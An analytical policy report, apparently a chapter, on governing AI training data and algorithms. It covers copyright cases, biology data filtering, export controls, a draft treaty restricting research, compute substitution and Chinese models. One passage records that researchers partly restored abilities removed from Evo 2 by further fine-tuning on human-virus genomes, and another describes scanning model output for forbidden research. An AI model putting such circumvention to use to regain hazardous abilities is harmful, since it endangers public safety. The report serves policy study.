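Lawsuits have exposed more about training data than either disclosure law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors established that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. No public summary is this specific. The plaintiffs learned these details because American courts can order a company to hand over internal records.

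The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court gave preliminary approval that September. The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw any model.

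If a book averages 100,000 tokens, those books contain 48 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of a ten-trillion-token dataset. Anthropic paid about three cents per token, and at that rate the whole dataset would cost $300 billion. The payment settled a piracy claim and was not a market price for a licence, but it shows why developers resist rules that would make them pay for each work.

Other judges have reached different results. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books. He added that other authors might win with better evidence. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures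 used to train it. New suits have followed, including one filed by music publishers in January 2026 that seeks more than $3 billion from Anthropic.

Even repeated copyright victories for authors would not control AI capabilities, because copyright owners can license their work to any developer that pays and have no particular reason to ask what the resulting model could do. Sastry and colleagues add that intellectual property law works poorly across borders, and they worry that limits on access to information will mainly burden those who obey the law.

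### Removing hazardous biology

Filtering training data is the one control aimed directly at a dangerous ability. Before training, a developer removes material that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They screened documents with a list of key terms, passed the suspicious ones to a classifier, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The models knew much less about dangerous biology and did no worse on unrelated tests. They stayed that way through further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the models could use it.

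A filter also protects less when the data is easy to find elsewhere. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers then restored some of the ability the filter was meant to prevent by training the model further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. In early 2026, scientists proposed in *Science* that governments restrict access to a small class of new biological data according to how dangerous it is. This is more promising than withdrawing old data, because new data comes from a limited number of laboratories and nobody has copied it yet.

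Neither the European nor the Californian disclosure law requires developers to filter hazardous biology out of their data. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered GPT-6 Astra's data for "quality and safety", which leaves unclear whether it removed any hazardous biology.

### Where data ends and an algorithm begins

Suppose a company has 100 trillion tokens of web text and writes a classifier that picks out the best tenth. It can now train a better model with the same compute, without having collected any new documents. The improvement is in the data, but the company achieved it with software, and many estimates of algorithmic progress include such gains.

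A rule that covers only one of the two inputs will therefore miss part of the other. If a government banned the export of the classifier, the company could sell the filtered text instead, and the buyer would get most of the benefit without seeing the code. A disclosure rule for data has the opposite gap. The European template shows that a developer crawled the web but not how it chose what to keep, because the Commission treated curation as a trade secret. Environments are even harder to classify as data or algorithms, since the program that scores the model's attempts is code.

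Synthetic data creates a similar problem for rules about compute. If a model with 32 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, it uses about

2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 6.4 × 10²² FLOP

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator who counted only this training run would miss more than half of the compute. The AI Act includes synthetic data generation in its description of training compute, but to check the total, an inspector would have to separate the generation of training data from ordinary use of the same model.

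### Compute, data and algorithms compared

The ratings below cover the four properties that Sastry and colleagues used, plus verifiability. They differ from the original ratings only on algorithms, which score lower on quantifiability and slightly higher on excludability.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High: large sites need conspicuous buildings, power and cooling | Low: stored data looks like any other files, though crawlers leave traces on the sites they visit | Low: a new method needs no unusual purchases or buildings |
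| Verifiable | Medium: invoices and power records support a claim, but chips lack tamper-resistant meters | Low: an inspector needs the dataset itself and cannot be sure it is complete | Low: proof usually requires revealing the method or detailed results |
| Excludable | High: the holder of a chip can cut off its power or network | Medium: owners can withhold private collections and environments, but not web text that others have copied | Low to medium: secrecy often delays competitors by months, and publication ends it |
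| Quantifiable | High: FLOP are a common unit, despite disputes over what to include | Medium: tokens measure volume but not quality, and suit environments badly | Low: the gain depends on the test, the scale and the older method |
| Concentrated in few hands | High: a few firms design and make advanced chips | Low: anyone can crawl the web, though a few firms hold the largest stores of user data | Medium: a few laboratories find many of the best methods, but others soon follow |

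## Controlling techniques directly by law or treaty

A government that considered a technique dangerous could try to restrict the technique itself, as it does chips, rather than depend on the developer to keep it secret. American law already gives officials some power over technical knowledge.

### What export law covers

The United States controls most civilian exports, including AI chips, through the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to knowledge as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the regulations' scope, treats sending technology abroad as an export. It also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export" (section 734.13). A release can happen in conversation (section 734.15), so if an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled method to a visiting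 Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China.

The regulations cover far more items than they require a licence for. A company needs a licence for a covered item only if another part of the regulations requires one (section 734.2), so officials would have to add a training method to the control list before anyone needed permission to share it.

Even then, anyone could end the government's control over the method by publishing it. The regulations do not apply to unclassified technology that people can find in a library, hear about at an open conference or read on a public website (section 734.7). They also exempt fundamental research, which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions (section 734.8). A company that keeps a result to itself loses this exemption. If an American laboratory had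 invented GRPO, the export rules would have applied while the laboratory was already keeping the method secret, but not after it posted the method online for competitors to read.

The research exemption follows President Reagan's 1985 directive, which held that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government should classify research when it needs secrecy. Officials have made exceptions to the rule on publication. Encryption software can remain controlled after someone posts it online, and so can files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Officials could add training code to these exceptions. But the regulations don't cover a printed book of encryption source code, and a paper that explains a training method is more like that book than a gun file.

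### Cryptography, the hydrogen bomb and secret patents

Cryptography is the closest precedent, because an encryption method is also mathematics that can be copied for free. Until 1996 the State Department controlled encryption software as a munition. According to Lawfare, the export rules restricted Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, from sharing Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was a form of expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The panel's reasoning is influential but does not bind any court.

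Because of the controls, American companies sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad through much of the 1990s. But foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and anyone could run it on a home computer. A method for training frontier models is easier to contain, because it is of little use without a large cluster. Containing it becomes harder as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

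Nuclear law goes further. Under the "born secret" doctrine, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government used the doctrine to get a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together largely from public sources. The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed a letter with similar information and the government dropped the case. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research, but acknowledge that the Supreme Court never ruled on whether it violates the right to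 free speech.

The nuclear precedent shows that a state can claim control over knowledge that private citizens create, but it is a poor guide to whether such control would work for AI. Someone who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are rare and hard to make, so a leak does limited damage. Nuclear secrecy also began inside a government project, whereas private companies in several countries already hold most AI know-how. Scher and colleagues concede that this makes a ban harder.

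The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor not to disclose, publish or use an invention described in a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But the orders affect only people who apply for a patent, and an AI company that wants to keep a method secret has no reason to apply.

### The attempt to control model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the product of training instead of the method. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Weights are easier to guard than a technique because they are large files that few employees need to handle. The rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. It covered only advanced closed-weight models, according to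 Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing the weights.

For models trained abroad, the rule relied on hardware: American law covered the weights if the data centre used chips under American control. Further training did not exempt a model from the rule.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these reasons was specific to model weights. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced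 Semiconductors* (2026) removed it and stated that the government had never enforced it. Nobody therefore knows how well a control on weights would have worked. The replacement mentions "algorithmic theft" among the threats that advanced AI could support, but the controls it adds apply to chips and remote access to them.

A new control on weights would also raise the free-speech question that Bernstein raised. The *Lawfare* article that recounts his case argues that the ruling should not protect weights, because people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights only instruct machines. Another *Lawfare* article argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", which would subject any restriction to the strictest review in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends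 building protections for speech into any licensing system. Techniques have a stronger claim to protection than weights because researchers explain them to one another in papers and readable code, the kind of communication that Bernstein defended.

### A treaty against better methods

The most detailed proposal for restricting techniques is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which goes well beyond export law. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities.

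Article VIII would also restrict research into training methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, methods of training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips and ways of making them. An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Publishing DeepSeek's paper on GRPO would probably have been illegal. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

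Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a cap on compute would fail without such restrictions. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. After a little over four years, the run would need less than 10²² FLOP, and the treaty would not require approval for it. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong. They also worry about sudden jumps like the one the transformer brought, and about new approaches to AI that need little compute.

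Barnett agrees in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The argument for limiting research is sound if methods would otherwise keep improving at close to the past rate, but they might not, since a ban on large training runs would also stop researchers from testing ideas at scale.

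### How inspectors would check

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the interviewee's own government could oversee the conversation. Officials would also track where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

If someone produced credible evidence of a hidden project, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But an inspection would need a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. On a plain reading, either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a country refuse a challenge inspection, though no government has ever requested one, according to Scher (2026), in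 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

That paper sets out 28 possible measures, and one of the most useful is to check methods instead of people. A group might discover a technique on a small hidden cluster but need a large, monitored one to make full use of it. Inspectors would review the training code on the large cluster for relevant methods that were not already known, perhaps using software so that no person saw trade secrets. The review would not stop a group that had enough hidden chips to train the final model.

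Even people who want an AI treaty rarely propose tracking researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only two, both with Scher as an author, included monitoring researchers' employment.

### Whether few people can advance the frontier

A system of interviews is practical only if there are not too many people to interview. Scher and colleagues offer a range of estimates:

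| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom one laboratory head would trust with the compute for a frontier model | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from adding up the contributors listed for six models, which gave 2,708, and allowing for companies that do not list theirs.

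These numbers describe who does the work now, but many more people might be able to do some of it. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Inventors developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, which a university group could afford. The treaty would leave twice that capacity unmonitored.

Scher replies that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so advancing the frontier takes more compute than a small group has. A criminal ban would also deter investors and most researchers. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of improvement would take 10 to 100 years. This estimate may be too hopeful, since a ban would drive out cautious researchers first and leave the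 most determined. Still, the people who matter most seem few enough to track at present.

### Whether governments can monitor them

A person thinking about a training method leaves no physical evidence comparable to the uranium that nuclear inspectors look for. Interviews work only if people tell the truth or inspectors can detect their lies. Polygraphs might add a little evidence, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may hide classified research just as they hide military data centres. Even a government with no secret programme would struggle to prove it.

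Barnett answers that a state could hardly recruit many of the best researchers in such a small field without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues add that governments could pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War. These are good answers for large programmes, but those also need many chips, which inspectors could look for anyway. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware would be harder to detect. Monitoring researchers is therefore weakest against small projects that need little compute, which a compute cap would also miss.

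Even effective monitoring would require governments to watch thousands of people who had committed no crime and forbid them to teach or publish some of what they knew. Secrecy could also slow safety research, because scientists find one another's mistakes by reading one another's papers. In the United States, a requirement to submit papers for official review would face the same objection as the licensing system in Bernstein's case. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, an early analysis of the legal problem, Mark (2025) finds that the Constitution significantly constrains how the government can regulate AI.

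Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse for freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is both likely and dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could use legal powers over research for political repression or to suppress legitimate work, and they suggest narrow powers, international oversight and transparency to prevent abuse. As precedents, they cite US restrictions on publications about nuclear weapons and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But those biologists limited their own work voluntarily, which is very different from a ban with prison sentences.

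### Whether officials can separate safety from capability

The treaty would end once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years, so it has to allow safety research. Some of the most useful safety research has also made AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step toward safer AI. OpenAI later used the approach to build ChatGPT. An official who read the 2017 paper would have had good reason to approve it. Research on applications poses a similar problem, because a more efficient way to train a model on medical images may also work on text.

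Scher and colleagues would leave such cases to a permanent body that could revise its categories as the science changed. They point to the American agency that makes similar decisions about nuclear secrets, but they do not offer a test that would settle the cases. Scher's later paper proposes that high-risk laboratories register their research plans in advance, but it concedes that it is hard to predict what research will lead to and leaves open where the boundary should be.

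This is the weakest premise. Inspectors cannot verify compliance with an unclear rule, and honest researchers would not know what it allowed. If the rule were too narrow, researchers could keep improving methods under the name of safety, and if it were too broad, it would block the research that would allow the treaty to end.

### Whether AI systems replace the researchers

Interviews and employment records are of little use if AI systems do the research. Anyone can copy a model, and a hidden project with enough chips would no longer need to recruit experts, who might talk or whose absence might be noticed. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the research much by themselves. METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests this has changed.

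Scher accepts the objection but argues that monitoring a machine raises fewer legal and moral problems than monitoring a person. Data centres could scan what their models write for signs of forbidden research, or run only approved models. Governments could also try to keep models from becoming good at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data. Scanning and model approval work only on chips that inspectors know about, and a limit on training data doesn't affect existing models.

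Barnett explains that those models are hard to control because a cluster of a few chips can run a model that may have taken 10,000 or more to train, and because no one can prove that every copy of the weights has been deleted. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Barnett concludes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate their work, and that governments should act before then. They may have little time, because open-weight models are close behind closed ones and a treaty cannot recall copies already downloaded.

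## Whether better algorithms still depend on large amounts of compute

Governments that cannot restrict a technique directly may still be able to slow its development by restricting chips. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and developers need more to turn a good idea into a strong model. If both needs are large, rules on compute also affect algorithmic progress and who benefits from widely known techniques. If a few chips are enough to find and use better methods, each better method weakens those rules.

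### Researchers and experiments as inputs

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. Taxi drivers and taxis are complements, because a company with ten cars gains little by hiring a hundredth driver. In AI research the two inputs are the researchers' work, L, and the compute for their experiments, K. A standard formula combines them into a single amount of research effort:

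F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.) Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of effort, and then adds researchers but no chips:

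| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort cannot exceed 2, however many people the laboratory hires. Under the same formula, if a government's chip restrictions cut the laboratory's compute by nine-tenths, research effort would fall to 18% of its old level at an elasticity of 0.5, but only to 43% at an elasticity of 2.

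Finding better AI algorithms may or may not require large amounts of compute. Good researchers waste fewer experiments, and they can often learn from small ones. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so someone eventually has to test them at large scale.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind existed for the whole period, and give 27 observations of one company in one year. Over that time researchers' pay rose while the price of a FLOP fell. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per person. The formula above implies that

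ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should grow by a factor of 2^σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity σ at 2.58, so a doubling of relative wages was associated with about six times as much compute per researcher. At that elasticity, a laboratory with 100 times the researchers and no extra chips would get about 35 times the research effort.

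They then changed one assumption. Experiments on a larger model cost more, so a fixed amount of research compute pays for fewer useful experiments as the leading models grow. In the second version they replaced K with the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier:

E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x accounts for what can be learned from smaller runs, so if a run one-thousandth the size of the main one gives reliable results, x is 1,000. The price of a FLOP fell, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

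The choice between these results therefore matters a great deal, but the data are too weak to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant from year to year, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, so the second version's very close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's finding that experiments take most of the research and development budget suggests that one-third is too low.

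The first estimate is not very stable either. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a figure below 1 would change the conclusion.

The second version does identify what to look for, namely whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

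### Techniques that help only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) tests whether the gains from individual techniques depend on large amounts of compute. It calls a technique compute-dependent if its gains depend on the scale of the training run, and compute-independent if its gains are similar in small and large runs.

They first estimated compute-equivalent gains from published results. The techniques they classed as compute-dependent had the largest gains: 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention. In ordinary attention, the transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length (n²). Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones, so the number grows as n × √n. This reduces the comparisons roughly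 tenfold for a text of 100 tokens and a hundredfold for 10,000.

The compute-independent techniques produced much smaller gains. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and rotary position embedding, which encodes how far apart two tokens are, each produced a gain of about 1.7.

These figures are rough. The upper estimate for the mixture of experts comes from comparing the training times of two models that differ in many other ways, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at only about 2. Sparse attention depends on the length of the text as well as on training compute, so the classification mixes two kinds of scale.

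The team then trained small models with 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding techniques to a basic design and counting the steps each needed to match its loss. A result of 2 means the technique needed half as many steps:

| Technique | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
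| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A researcher who tried sparse attention only on the smaller model would have rejected it, because it nearly doubled the compute needed. On the larger model, it did about as well as the basic design. The true improvement may be greater than the table shows. Both compute-dependent techniques ended with a lower loss than the basic design on the larger model, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the paper's formula.

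The other techniques, labeled "compute-independent", may still depend on scale, since their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000, so the techniques may mainly speed up early learning. Both models were also thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. The experiment shows that small tests can mislead, but it cannot show how much any of these techniques would help frontier models.

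This finding means that hardware controls cannot stop progress, because a developer with few chips can still find and use modest improvements. Controls could slow the largest gains, though, since those in the sample needed large amounts of compute. FlashAttention is a partial exception. It barely changed the number of steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, which would help a developer short of chips.

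A large laboratory also has an advantage in finding techniques that work at every scale, because it can try more of them. In a 2025 interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described how researchers look at many ideas in small runs, test the promising ones at medium scale, and take those that still work into larger experiments before changing the main recipe. Barnett's study of the innovations in two large models suggests that a university group can do the first stage. Someone with far more compute still has to show that an idea works in a large model.

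### Who gains when everyone has the technique

Compute also matters after a technique has spread. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same money produces a better model, so developers who were already ahead improve too. They adapted both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a system needs.

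The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, which accounts for roughly a fourfold saving. Better methods and more specialised arithmetic on the chips would have to explain most of the remaining fiftyfold saving.

Suppose one developer has 10²⁶ FLOP for its next training run and another has 10²⁴. A model gains some dangerous ability at an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, measured by today's methods, and a worse one at 5 × 10²⁶. Both developers then adopt a technique with a tenfold gain:

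| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute before | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Effective compute after | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Reaches the first danger level | Before and after | Only after |
| Reaches the second danger level | Only after | Neither before nor after |

The larger developer has 100 times as much effective compute both before and after the technique, so the technique does not help the smaller one catch up. But it does move the smaller developer past a fixed danger level. Chip controls therefore still work for a government that cares about which country or company leads, but they fail if the government wants to keep most people from getting a particular ability.

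A scale-dependent technique changes this result. If the gain were twentyfold for the larger developer and twofold for the smaller, their effective compute would be 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap would widen from 100-fold to 1,000-fold, and the smaller developer would remain below the first danger level. Such techniques strengthen the performance effect and weaken the access effect, so compute controls last longer.

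The access effect still occurs eventually. Without adding physical compute, the smaller developer would match the larger one's original model after about 4.6 years at the 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining, or after two years at Epoch AI's broader estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. Pilz and colleagues see this delay as a chance to prepare. Since the largest investors usually encounter dangerous abilities first, they can test for them, warn governments and use their better models for defence, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Overseeing these investors can therefore address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

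The delay helps less in some fields than in others. A stronger model can help repair software, but even a very capable one may not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them very little since. If a dangerous task has a ceiling like that, the leader will have no better tool for it than anyone else.

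The basic model also assumes that developers can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues recognise that a company can remove this barrier by publishing its model's weights. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by a few months, much less than the 2 to 4.6 years in the example. For many users, the delay depends on when a developer with enough compute decides to release a model's weights.

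### DeepSeek's results, read both ways

American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to chips, so their models are the nearest thing to a test of whether better algorithms still depend on large amounts of compute. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which are H100s that Nvidia modified to meet the export rules of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s and performed about as well or worse. On these figures, DeepSeek needed about one-eleventh of the chip time. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that export controls cannot keep a country from building near-frontier models.

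DeepSeek's V3 can also support the opposite conclusion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used ordinary scaling formulas to predict that training V3 should have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. That makes DeepSeek's low figure believable, and it suggests that the company got its savings within the usual relationship between size, data and compute. The check does not cover how well V3 performs, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek's methods improved on other people's.

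DeepSeek itself has said that it needs more chips. Its chief executive told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported results comparable with GPT-5 on reasoning tests, achieved partly by using more compute. The model had less world knowledge than the best closed models, which DeepSeek attributed to its smaller amount of training compute and planned to fix by scaling up pretraining. V3.2 also usually needed more tokens to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which offset some of the compute savings each time someone ran it.

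*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) matched the best closed models on many reasoning tests but still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on general knowledge. Within the V4 family, the larger model knew much more than the smaller one, as DeepSeek expected from their sizes. Better methods seem to replace compute more easily for reasoning than for knowledge. Distillation also passes on reasoning more readily than other abilities, so an American company may have paid for some of the compute that DeepSeek appears to have saved.

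Scarce compute may also encourage developers to look for efficient methods. DeepSeek designed the architecture of its September 2026 model, V4.1-Flash, to make rereading long texts cheap. Early outside evidence suggested that the model performed well for its price but had no clear lead in ability (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Its efficiency does not show that export controls failed to slow DeepSeek, because nobody can observe what the company would have done with unlimited chips.

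Moonshot's experience shows that a good training method does not remove the need for inference compute. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the company's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems despite limited computing resources. Demand then exceeded the compute Moonshot had available, and in July it stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Turning away subscribers leaves a company with less revenue and user feedback to use in developing its next model.

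Some Chinese AI companies may have had better chips than export controls were meant to allow. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of their models. Training starts from random numbers, which leave traces in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs searched for hardware settings that would reproduce these traces and matched six models released since April 2026, from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100. Unemployment Labs says the traces identify the chips that created the starting weights but don't prove that the models were trained on Blackwells. If they were, some of the 2026 models' apparent algorithmic efficiency came from better hardware. DeepSeek's 2025 results are less affected, since earlier models from the same companies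 matched the older generation of chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips legally by renting them abroad. The American rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing speed, in one data centre or several working as one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) gives the equivalent as roughly 750 H100s.

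DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3. At that rate, a cluster at the threshold, with 750 H800s, could repeat the run in about 155 days, and better methods since then would shorten that. The same cluster would take far too long to train the largest models of 2026. The rule therefore restricts frontier training much more than it restricts efforts to repeat what others have done, as the two effects described by Pilz and colleagues would predict.

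Moonshot reacted within days by abandoning a plan to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the matter said it expected that interval to grow to a year or longer if it lost overseas compute entirely, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Moving to yearly releases would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before.

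This is a company's forecast, passed on by unnamed sources. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so some of the rented chips could keep running into February 2027. Moonshot may also find other suppliers or adjust its methods.

If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the lag is due to chip controls and how much to safeguards against distillation. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that American safeguards against distillation had already helped to delay it, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers had estimated in October that losing access to distillation would increase their lag from between three and six months to about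 nine.

Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the design has made up for some of the compute Z.AI lacked, though the company evidently still wanted a larger model.

### When AI systems do the research
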